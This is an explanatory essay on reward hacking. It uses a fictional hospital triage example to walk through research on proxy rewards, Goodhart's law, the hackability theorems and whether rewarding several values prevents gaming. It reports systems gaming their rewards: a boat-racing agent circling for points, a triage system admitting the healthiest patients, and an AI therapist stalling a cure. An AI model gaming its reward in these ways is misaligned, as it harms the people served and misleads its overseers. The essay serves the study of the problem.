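# Reward hacking through proxy measures: the hospital triage example and whether rewarding several values prevents it

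## The triage example and the terms it needs

Reward hacking is a failure in which a system scores well on the measure its designers gave it but does badly at what they wanted. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the most numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early, well-known case. The company trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It did not finish the race, but it averaged 20 per cent more points than human players.

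The boat example has low stakes, but the same failure is worrying when the number being rewarded stands for people's welfare. One common proposal for preventing it is to reward several values instead of one. Hospital triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for all of them, is a convenient test case because a few lines of multiplication are enough to show the failure.

### Sixty patients, thirty beds

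Suppose sixty patients arrive at a hospital that has thirty free beds. Twenty are mildly ill, twenty seriously and twenty critically. Their chances of recovery depend on whether they get a bed.

| Group | Recovery with a bed | Recovery without a bed | Gain from a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Serious | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Critical | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

In this thought experiment, a hospital hands admissions to an automated system, requires it to fill every bed, and tells it to maximize the recovery rate of admitted patients. The percentages are fictional.

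The system admits patients in order of their chance of recovering with a bed, highest first. It admits all 20 mild patients, of whom 19.6 recover on average, and 10 serious patients, of whom 8 recover. That makes 27.6 recoveries in 30 beds, a score of 92%. The patients without beds are 10 serious patients with a 30% chance of recovery, of whom 3 recover on average, and 20 critical patients with a 5% chance, of whom 1 recovers. In total, 31.6 of the 60 patients recover.

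If the hospital instead gives the beds to the 20 serious patients and 10 of the critical ones, 16 of the serious and 4 of the critical recover, so the score is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The 20 mild patients do nearly as well at home, where 19 of them recover, and the 10 critical patients without beds add an expected 0.5 recoveries. The total is 39.5 recoveries, about eight more than before, even though the score is 25 points lower.

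The recovery rate ranks these two ways of running the ward in the wrong order because it counts an admitted patient's whole chance of recovery, including the part that doesn't depend on the bed. A mild patient has a 98% chance of recovering with a bed and a 95% chance without one, so the bed adds only 3 percentage points. By that measure, mild patients should be admitted last. With no beds, 26 of the sixty patients would recover. Admitting the mild first adds 5.6 recoveries, and admitting the serious first adds 13.5. Without the rule that every bed must be filled, the system could raise its score even further, to 98%, by admitting only the 20 mild patients. Ten beds would then be empty, and 26.6 of the sixty patients would recover.

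A hospital would choose the recovery rate of admitted patients as its measure mostly because anyone with the discharge records can calculate it. Measuring the benefit of a bed would require comparing a patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient without one, which isn't in any record.

The fictional percentages roughly resemble those in real triage. In *Outcome of cancer patients considered for intensive care unit admission*, a study of 780 patients at two Dutch university hospitals, doctors judged 42.6% too well to benefit from intensive care and 8.4% too sick, and admitted the remaining 49%. Patients judged too well usually do fine without intensive care. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* found that 93% of those one unit refused for that reason had an uneventful course. *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals* reports that at a rural South African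 teaching hospital, 84% of patients refused as too sick died within seven days, compared with 5.88% (one patient) of those refused as too well. These outcomes bear only on the table's column for patients without a bed, because refused patients did not get one. Real groups are also less clearly separated than those in the table. In the Dutch study, 22.3% of the patients first judged too well entered intensive care after a second request.

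### What a count of recoveries leaves out

The obvious repair is to reward recoveries among all sixty patients. On these percentages, the system would then give the thirty beds to the 20 serious and 10 critical patients. This would produce an expected 39.5 recoveries, and no other use of the beds would produce more. For most purposes this is a far better instruction, but it still leaves out much of what people want from a hospital.

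The count does not reflect whether access is fair. Ten beds go to the critical group, which has twenty members with identical chances. The hospital could draw lots, or it could choose the ten who live in the richest district or the ten whose relatives complain most. The count is 39.5 whichever method it uses.

The count of recoveries also leaves out how patients die. On average, 20.5 patients do not recover even under the better allocation, and the count is the same whether they die with pain relief and their families beside them or on a trolley in a corridor. Later quality of life is left out too. A patient who walks home and a patient who will always need a ventilator each add one, provided the hospital's definition of recovery covers both. A treatment that raises the chance of recovery by one percentage point but causes three weeks of agony is, by this count, a better treatment.

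A system that maximises the count would sacrifice these things, not just overlook them. An hour of nursing spent on comfort might have gone towards another recovery, so the system would give up comfort whenever the two compete.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

A system's reward function is the rule that gives it a number for each outcome or action. Designers build or train the system to make that number as large as possible. They may write the rule by hand, as the hospital did, or use a reward model, a trained network that predicts how people would rate an output. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "admit the mild first, then the serious" or "admit the serious first, then the critical".

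The true objective is what the designers care about. They usually cannot write it down or measure it in full, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers choose a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the example of a person who cares about health and counts steps. The quantities that are hardest to measure tend to matter most. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that clicks and viewing time are easy to record but often work against wellbeing, which is hard to measure.

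Reward hacking has a formal definition, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, were the first to give. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π collects. A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true objective. The triage example fits this description exactly if we treat the total number of recoveries as the true objective for now. Suppose π admits serious cases first and π′ admits mild cases first. When the hospital switches from π to π′, the proxy rises from 67% to 92%, while recoveries fall from 39.5 to 31.6.

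A proxy is hackable if such a pair of policies exists, even if a system never comes across it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the term reward hacking for cases where optimisation steadily shifts a system's behaviour towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. Neither account requires any wish to cheat, and the triage system, which only does arithmetic, has none. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the literature as agreeing that the gap between proxy and true quality is a property of the proxy and not of the optimiser's intent.

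Whether a system finds the bad policy depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely it searches for ways to raise its reward. Pan and colleagues define a similar term, optimisation power, as the range of policies effectively open to the system. This range grows with model size, training time, the actions the system can take and the information it receives.

With the same reward function, whether a system games its measure can depend solely on which actions it can take. Suppose doctors control admissions and put serious patients first, while the system controls only treatment. It finds improvements that raise the recovery rate in a bed from 80% to 85% for serious patients and from 40% to 45% for critical ones. The score rises from 67% to 72%, and total recoveries rise from 39.5 to 41. At this point the recovery rate looks like a good measure. Then the hospital lets the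 system choose the patients as well. It admits mild cases first, which raises the score to 94% while total recoveries fall from 41 to 32.1.

The general form of this observation is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's own wording, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Among wards that take similar patients, a high recovery rate may well go with good care, but choosing patients to raise the rate destroys that regularity.

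### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Pan and colleagues trained agents in simulators on nine deliberately faulty rewards, and they sort such faults into three types. Their running example is traffic, but each type has a counterpart on the ward.

Misweighting means that a reward includes the right values but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a traffic controller might be rewarded for reducing both commuting time and carbon emissions but penalized too little for the hard acceleration that causes the emissions. In the hospital, suppose a serious patient could receive either of two treatments. The harsh one gives an 80% chance of recovery and ten days of severe pain, and the gentle one gives a 70% chance and two days. If the correct weights are 1 for a recovery and −0.05 for each day of severe pain, the harsh treatment is worth 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and the gentle one 0.70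 − 0.10 = 0.60. If someone instead sets the penalty for a day of pain at 0.01, the harsh treatment scores 0.70 and the gentle one 0.68, so the patient gets the harsh one even though the reward includes pain. Any penalty below 0.0125 a day has the same result, and it is hard to say how anyone would know whether their penalty was below that threshold.

Ontological misspecification means using a different quantity to stand for the concept the designers have in mind. Congestion could mean long journeys or low average speed, and one can improve without the other. Recovery is just as hard to define. If the hospital records a recovery whenever a patient leaves alive within seven days, it counts a seriously ill patient who needs and gets twelve days of treatment as a failure, but would count the same patient as a success if it sent them home too early, on day six.

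A reward with a scope misspecification measures the right thing over too narrow a range of people, places or time. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The original triage reward has the same fault. It rightly measures recovery, but in only thirty of the sixty people, and the system pushes the deaths into the other thirty. A hospital that stops tracking patients on the day of discharge also has this fault, because it measures over too short a time.

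A value that the reward omits, such as dignity in the example, does not fit neatly into this scheme. One of the nine faulty rewards ignored the political cost of Covid restrictions, and Pan and colleagues label it ontological. Neth instead treats omission as a separate category, distinguishing proxies that respond to only some of the relevant features from those that combine the right features too crudely and those that merely correlate with what matters. Neth's division is more useful for judging the proposal to reward several values, because adding a value directly fixes its omission but does not fix a bad definition or a narrow scope. Each added value also brings another weight that somebody can get wrong.

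### The proposal to reward several values

The proposal has two easily confused versions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack than a single one. The rewards would be different proxies for the same informal objective, and designers could combine them by taking the average or the minimum. A hospital following the first version would measure recovery in three ways, such as from discharge records, a telephone call after a month and an independent examination. Hendrycks and colleagues make a broader proposal, for research on systems that balance many different values, because designers may be unsure which values are best. The balance is meant to keep any one value from accidentally dominating or subverting the others. A hospital following the second version would measure recovery, pain, dignity, later quality of life and fair access.

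A multi-value reward, like the one in the broader version, is a reward function built from several separately measured values. The simplest way to build one is linear weighting, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Designers can also set a floor, a minimum level that a value must reach no matter how much the others gain.

The case for rewarding several values rests on compression, which Wang and colleagues identify as one cause of reward hacking. Compression reduces a rich objective to a signal so simple that very different behaviours earn the same score. For example, a patient's death in comfort and a death in a corridor score the same if the reward doesn't measure dignity. Adding a measure of dignity separates the two, so the system can no longer sacrifice dignity without lowering its reward.

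The case against the claim that rewarding several values prevents reward hacking starts with a caveat in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself, that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards together. In the ward example, the reward could average the recovery rate of admitted patients with a second value, the share of admitted patients who are free of severe pain. If that share is 95% for the mild, 60% for the serious and 30% for the critical, admitting the mild first scores 88% and admitting the serious first scores 58%. Both values are worth having, but adding the second increases the margin in favour of the wrong policy from 25 points to 29, because both measures cover only admitted patients and healthier patients improve both.

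A single number is sometimes enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that one score can order the options perfectly for a particular task, and attributes the danger to missing or misvalued information combined with an optimiser that can exploit it. In the triage example, switching from the recovery rate of admitted patients to recoveries among all sixty saved about eight people without adding another value to the reward. Results on trained models are mixed. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a second reward delayed an image generator's hacking and made it milder but did not end it, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the combined reward as something that can itself be hacked.

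Several kinds of evidence bear on the proposal, each with different strengths and weaknesses. Researchers can prove results in mathematical models, but a real ward may not meet the models' assumptions. In simulations, researchers know the true objective exactly because they wrote it. Treatment policies learned from patient records come closer to triage, but nobody can treat the same patients again under a different policy. Language models are heavily optimised, often against several criteria at once. Hospitals that answer to a single target show what people do in the system's place. Allocation rules that already weigh several values when care is scarce are the closest thing to the proposal in current practice.

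## Mathematical models of what happens to values the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that when resources are limited and raising any value uses some of them, a system that keeps raising its score ends up pushing every value omitted from its reward to its lowest possible level. Under these conditions, a hospital system rewarded for recovery but not dignity would eventually reduce dignity as far as possible. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives a first answer to whether adding values to a reward helps.

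### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility, the model's version of the true objective, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the model includes a cost function that rises with every attribute and must stay within a budget. Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

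The system starts from a feasible state and changes it bit by bit. Its proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy score eventually approaches its highest possible value. They assume almost nothing about how the system gets there, so the result doesn't depend on the algorithm.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled on a state with the highest score it can get, and dignity, which the reward omits, is still above its lower bound. Lowering dignity slightly would leave the score unchanged and free resources that could be used to increase recovery. This would raise the score without exceeding the resource limit, so the original state did not have the highest achievable score. The system can therefore settle only where every omitted attribute is at its lower bound.

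This argument holds no matter how many values the reward includes. If the reward includes nine out of ten values, the tenth still ends up at its minimum.

Neth points out that the proof also applies when the rewarded attributes have no value themselves and only correlate with what people want. If people care only about x and the system is rewarded only for y, x falls to its minimum, however strongly the two correlated before.

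This result depends mostly on the cost function, which is also the assumption least likely to hold in a real ward. Because every attribute always uses resources in the model, cutting any of them always frees some. In practice, pain relief may help patients get out of bed and recover sooner. A system rewarded for recovery would then keep as much pain relief as helps recovery and cut only the rest.

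### Four values on one ward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content, and the same numbers can be used for the ward. Suppose people care about recovery, pain relief, fair access and dignity, and true utility is the sum of their four levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, so each one-point increase in a value uses more of this budget than the last. Raising recovery from 4 to 5 uses 9 units, and raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19. No value can fall below zero. The ward starts with all four at 4, which gives a utility of 16 and uses 64 units of the budget.

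The table gives the final state for rewards that add up one, two, three or all four of the values with equal weights.

| Values in the reward | Final level of each rewarded value | Final level of each omitted value | True utility | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| Two | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| Three | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| Four | 5 | none omitted | 20 | +4 |

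Each value added to the reward improves the outcome, which supports the proposal to reward several values. But a hospital that rewarded two values instead of one would still end up worse off than if it had never installed the system. It would have to reward three to end up better off, and its patients would still have no dignity.

The harm also comes late. With recovery alone in the reward, the system can first use the 36 unused units of the budget, which raises recovery from 4 to 7.2 without changing the other three values. Utility climbs from 16 to 19.2, so anyone who judged the system on its first few months would have called it a success. After that, more recovery has to come out of the other values. If the system cuts them equally, utility is back at 16 when recovery reaches 9.2 and the others have fallen to about 2.3 each. The losses are steepest at the end, where raising recovery from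 9.4 to 10 takes a total of 6 units from the other three values.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender behaves the same way. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. When they rewarded the first two, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. They also tried every other pair, and each eventually left utility below its starting level.

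### When the loss has no limit

On this ward, the worst possible result is a loss of 6 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss can be arbitrarily large, which depends on a mathematical property called compactness. For any chosen level of utility, however low, the relevant set contains every state that is within the budget and reaches at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds. The set is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below the chosen level.

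By the theorem, compactness holds at every level of utility if and only if incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. Unlimited damage means that, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, a low enough lower bound on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation ends at or below that level.

The proof extends the earlier one. Among the feasible states with a utility of at least −50, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of these states is compact. Cutting dignity a little further from that state, if its lower bound allows, frees resources that can be used to increase recovery. This raises the score above that of every state with a utility of at least −50, so a system that maximises the score must end up in a state with a utility below −50.

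Neth illustrates this with two attributes, happiness and beauty, which could equally be recovery (x) and dignity (y). True utility is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. If the reward contains only recovery and neither attribute can go below zero, the system cuts dignity to 0 and raises recovery to 4.25, so utility is 4.25.

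If dignity can fall as low as −10, the system lowers it to −10, which gains 0.07 units of recovery and leaves utility at −5.7. If dignity can fall to −100, utility ends at −95.7. Each further cut to dignity frees fewer resources than the one before, but it always frees some, and the reward doesn't penalize the cut.

Compactness holds, roughly, when returns diminish, meaning that the more people have of something, the less utility they get from spending further resources on it. Without diminishing returns, leaving a value out can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, neither x nor y can go below zero, and true utility is x + 2y. A system rewarded only for y puts everything into y and reaches a utility of 10, the highest possible. A hospital seems unlikely to be in this position, because an hour of nursing would always have to do more good when spent on recovery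 than on comfort, even after thousands of hours had gone to recovery.

### Neth's objections

Neth accepts that the system drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but doubts that compactness explains why this is bad. One reason is that the theorem's conclusion depends on the lower bounds being low enough, and they may not be. In the two-attribute example with bounds of zero, utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one gets worse and the other gets better.

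Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If nothing could be worse than −50, every feasible state would be worth at least −50, and those states extend downwards without limit once the lower bounds are ignored. Yet proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the system still ends up in the same corner. This matters for triage because the harm that can come to sixty patients is presumably finite, so the result about unlimited loss may not apply to a hospital.

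Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. The system puts all of them at their minimum, so it can't reach any of these states. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. A system that maximises the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were. Both conditions require only a ranking of states from better to worse, which is easier to obtain in a hospital than an exact scale of utility.

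On the four-value ward, Minimal Balance holds for every incomplete reward, because the best state has all four values at 5. Actual Balance fails, because a ward with one value at zero can still reach a utility of 17.3, above the starting 16. Rewarding only one or two values still leaves utility below 16, so Actual Balance guarantees harm but isn't necessary for it.

If the ward had started with all four values at 4.5, its utility would have been 18, Actual Balance would have held, and even the three-value reward would have made things worse. The better a hospital already is, the more complete the reward must be for the system to improve it.

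The result for three values also depends on how bad it is for the missing value to reach its minimum. If a complete loss of dignity counted as −5 instead of 0, the system would behave as before, since dignity isn't in its reward, but utility would end at 12.3 instead of 17.3. So a hospital can learn little from the number of values in the reward unless it also knows how much harm losing the missing ones could do.

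### Protecting values without rewarding them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies that don't require the reward to contain every value at once. One forbids the system from changing the attributes its reward omits. If the ward holds pain relief, access and dignity at 4 and rewards only recovery, recovery rises to 7.2 and stops there. Utility ends at 19.2, which is better than the 17.3 from rewarding three values and leaving the fourth unprotected.

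The other remedy is to let people change the reward, or switch the system off, as they see what it does. This doesn't help much against a system that may destroy a great deal of dignity for a tiny gain in recovery. In that worst case, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which gives up an omitted value only as much as it must to raise a rewarded one.

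With an efficient system, the designers should reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the most sensitive. For small enough changes, a higher score then guarantees higher utility. On a ward with recovery at 8 and dignity at 2, a small amount of extra resources does four times as much good if it goes to dignity rather than recovery. The designers should therefore reward what the hospital has neglected, which is probably not what it already measures.

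The two remedies work best together. If people keep changing the reward so that it contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the rest alone, the world converges on the best possible state. The ward can get there in three steps:

1. Reward recovery and pain relief and hold the other two values at 4. Both rise to 5.8, and utility reaches 19.7.
2. Reward recovery and access, and hold the other two where they are. Both end at 5, and utility reaches 19.8.
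3. Reward pain relief and dignity. Both end at 5, and utility reaches 20.

The reward never contains more than two values, but the ward ends up exactly where the four-value reward would have taken it.

Neth doubts that anyone could do this. Someone would have to measure every attribute at some point, and also how much each one currently matters. If people could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Holding dignity constant is also difficult if nobody can measure it. Neth's less demanding suggestion is to stop the system when things start to get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. People would need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell when the damage appears slowly or has other causes.

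Neth also considers using a set of proxies and making sure that the system does well on all of them. This is close to the proposal to reward several values. Neth concludes that it helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the set can still miss something that nobody can measure.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues asked whether optimising a proxy could go wrong at any point, not just at the end. They call a proxy unhackable if no switch between two available policies raises the proxy while lowering the true objective.

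In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot just picks a set of rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

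Wrong weights can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues draw from this the rule of thumb that a reward can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. A hospital could therefore reward recoveries alone only if comfort, fairness and dignity together could never outweigh one recovery. Few people would agree to that, particularly if one extra recovery meant hundreds of other patients went without pain relief.

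Even the safe version of the robot's reward stops being safe if the robot can act at random, because reward is linear. A policy's average total reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its average total reward is halfway between theirs, on both the proxy and the true objective.

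Cleaning all three rooms scores 2 on the proxy and has a true value of 3. Cleaning nothing scores 0 on both. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, the bottom of its range, but has a true value of 1, a third of the way up the true range. A robot that cleans the whole house with a probability of one in six and otherwise does nothing averages 0.33 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. If the owner replaces the kitchen-only policy with this one, the proxy score rises from 0 to 0.33, but the true value falls from 1 to 0.5.

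The same trick works whenever the proxy and the true objective place a policy at different fractions of the way from worst to best. Some mixture of the best and worst policies falls between those two points, so the measures disagree about whether the mixture or the original policy is better. To be unhackable, a proxy must place every policy at the same fraction as the true objective does, which means it ranks all policies identically. The only other unhackable proxy gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless.

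This first argument covers robots that toss a coin once and then stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for robots that choose at random afresh in each situation. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that rarely act at random. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and isn't constant. Such a proxy would exist for a hospital that let its system choose only among a dozen approved admission protocols, but the hospital would still have to find it.

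For a system that can randomise freely, a reward that includes only four of five values is therefore hackable, unless the fifth rises and falls with the others. A reward that includes all five but weights them slightly wrongly is also hackable for such a system. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examines this second kind of proxy.

### What limited optimisation changes

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts even a tiny loss of true reward, and it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be very good by the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could possibly solve climate change instead of washing dishes, even though it won't do so by accident. So the theorem doesn't show that a system with a hackable reward will do harm, and it gives no estimate of how much optimisation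 is safe.

Other results suggest that moderate optimisation is often fine. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy intensifies. More optimisation therefore always helps, always hurts, or switches between the two once. On the four-value ward, with recovery alone in the reward, the turning point came at 19.2. Errors in the proxy can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that training on the true reward can stall for a very long time at mediocre outputs, and that using a proxy that wrongly scores those outputs as bad avoids the delay.

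*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates that a fixed reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Here p is the system's highest chance, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any particular outcome. D measures how far the safe level of performance is above what the system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

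Suppose true rewards range from −1 to 1, the safe level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Five weights stored at 32 bits each take up 160 bits, though the definitions of the five values would add to that.

These figures are probably a poor guide to a hospital. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the system can't learn anything about one outcome from how good another is. A second version assumes it can do so within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. In a hospital, less pain is nearly always better, so a little information should help the system judge many more outcomes than either version assumes.

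The same paper includes a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can give, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better than it could with no information. The law doesn't specify that level. Stopping training early is one way to look for it, which researchers have tried with agents in simulated environments.

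### When the reward treats a means as an end

A reward can also fail by including something people want only for what it leads to. Most patients want to recover so they can go back to their lives, which makes recovery a means to wellbeing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for a means can ruin a policy.

The example has three states, which can stand for the stages of a stay in one rehabilitation bed. At first the patient is too ill for rehabilitation. Each day in this stage counts as 0, with a 1% chance of moving on to rehabilitation. A day of rehabilitation counts as −1 because it is exhausting, but the patient visibly recovers. The system can then send the patient home, which is worth 100 and lets a new patient take the bed, or keep the patient in rehabilitation day after day.

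If the system always sends patients home, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and is worth 99, or about 0.97 a day. If it keeps one patient in rehabilitation forever, the average is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

A reward of 100 for each patient who goes home, and nothing else, works well. The system earns 0.98 a day by sending patients home and nothing by keeping them. Suppose the designers also want to reward recovery, so they add 5 for each day of rehabilitation. The system now earns 5 a day by keeping the patient, but only 1.03 a day (105 every 102 days) by sending patients home. It therefore keeps the patient, so adding a value has turned a good reward into the worst possible one. Any rehabilitation reward above 0.99 a day, which is less than 1% of the reward for going home, would have had the same effect.

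Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state example. Any confusion of means and ends in the reward, however slight, gets the system stuck if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. This can happen because the system can't reach the valuable state often and can stay indefinitely in a state that leads there but is unpleasant in itself. If new patients became ready for rehabilitation after two days on average, sending them home would earn 26 a day instead of 1.03, and the extra 5 would do no harm.

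Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which a program played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the program climbed there and stayed. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist keeps asking for one-minute efforts and never moves on to longer ones.

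People can make this mistake without intending to. When they choose between two courses of events, they consider what each is likely to lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that the choices reflect only what has happened so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and there is enough data, the learned reward for each state equals its long-term value, up to a constant. A doctor who prefers to see a patient in rehabilitation because of what it is likely to lead to would teach the system that rehabilitation is good in itself.

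In some tasks designers can avoid the problem completely. Van Roy (2025) gives the example of chess in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. A player values the queen only because it helps to win, so designers can reward wins, penalise losses and give nothing for the queen. Ends and means are much harder to separate in a hospital. Pain relief is valuable in itself and also helps to get a patient moving, and recovery is likewise both an end and a means. Anyone who adds such values to a reward has to decide how much each is worth for its own sake, and in the rehabilitation example the margin for error was less than one point in a hundred.

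## Mathematical models of rewards that include several values

A reward can include everything people care about and still produce a poor result if it weights the values badly. Suppose the hospital with the four-value ward rewards all four values but gives recovery four times the weight of each of the others. The system then raises recovery to 9.2 and lets the other three fall to 2.3 each. Utility ends at 16.1, barely above the starting 16. It would have ended at 17.3 if the hospital had left one value out and weighted the other three equally.

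On this ward the levels always end up in the same ratio as the weights, so the effect of other errors is easy to calculate. If recovery has twice the weight of the others, utility ends at 18.9, not far below the best possible 20. At three times the weight it ends at 17.3, the same as if the hospital had omitted a value. Above about 4.05 times, the ward ends up worse off than if it had never installed the system. Two experienced doctors could probably disagree by that much about how important recovery is compared with dignity.

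Including a value at too low a weight gives some protection, because the system preserves a little of that value. In the earlier variant where a complete loss of dignity counts as −5, utility falls to 12.3 when the reward omits dignity, compared with 16.1 when the reward includes it with the bad weights.

### The worst that a complete reward can do

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* analyzes how much damage wrong trade-offs can do in general. In its model, human value and the system's reward depend on the same list of attributes, and both increase with each attribute. The system would therefore never reduce dignity without gaining on another attribute. The paper calls such a reward a tradeoff proxy, because it can differ from human value only in how it trades one attribute against another.

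A system that maximises a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. From any other state, it could raise its score by improving one attribute without lowering the rest. The possible damage therefore depends on how low human value gets on the frontier. The paper proves that, when the range of possible states is bounded, for any level of human value below the best achievable, some tradeoff proxy leads to that level or lower if and only if at least one point on the frontier is at that level or lower. The harder half of the proof constructs, for any point on the frontier, an increasing function that is highest exactly at that point.

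On the four-value ward, the frontier includes the state with recovery at 10 and the other values at zero, where utility is 10. A reward can therefore count all four values, each in the right direction, and still do as much damage as rewarding recovery alone. It can't do more damage, because no frontier state on this ward has a utility below 10. The paper's example is a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and is rewarded for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy leads it to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

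A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic, leading to the worst possible state for people, only when the set of possible states is unusual. The set must include a state that, compared with each of the others, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. That state can then be the worst one for people and the best one for the proxy.

The paper illustrates this with a rhombus whose long diagonal runs from top left to bottom right. The numerical example below applies it to a ward with two values, recovery and comfort. The true value counts recovery 1.6 times as heavily as comfort, and the proxy reverses these weights.

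| Corner of the rhombus | Comfort | Recovery | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Upper right | 6 | 6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Lower left | 4 | 4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Bottom right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

The system chooses the bottom right corner, which has the highest proxy score and the lowest true value of any state in the rhombus. A fairly modest error in the weights is enough to cause this. But unlike real wards, this ward cannot do badly on both values at once. If staff can waste resources until comfort and recovery are both zero, that state is worse than the bottom right corner, and no tradeoff proxy leads there. The paper calls regions like the rhombus possible but not very natural. It says the same of regions where no tradeoff proxy does any harm, such as a rectangle, where both values can reach their maximum together.

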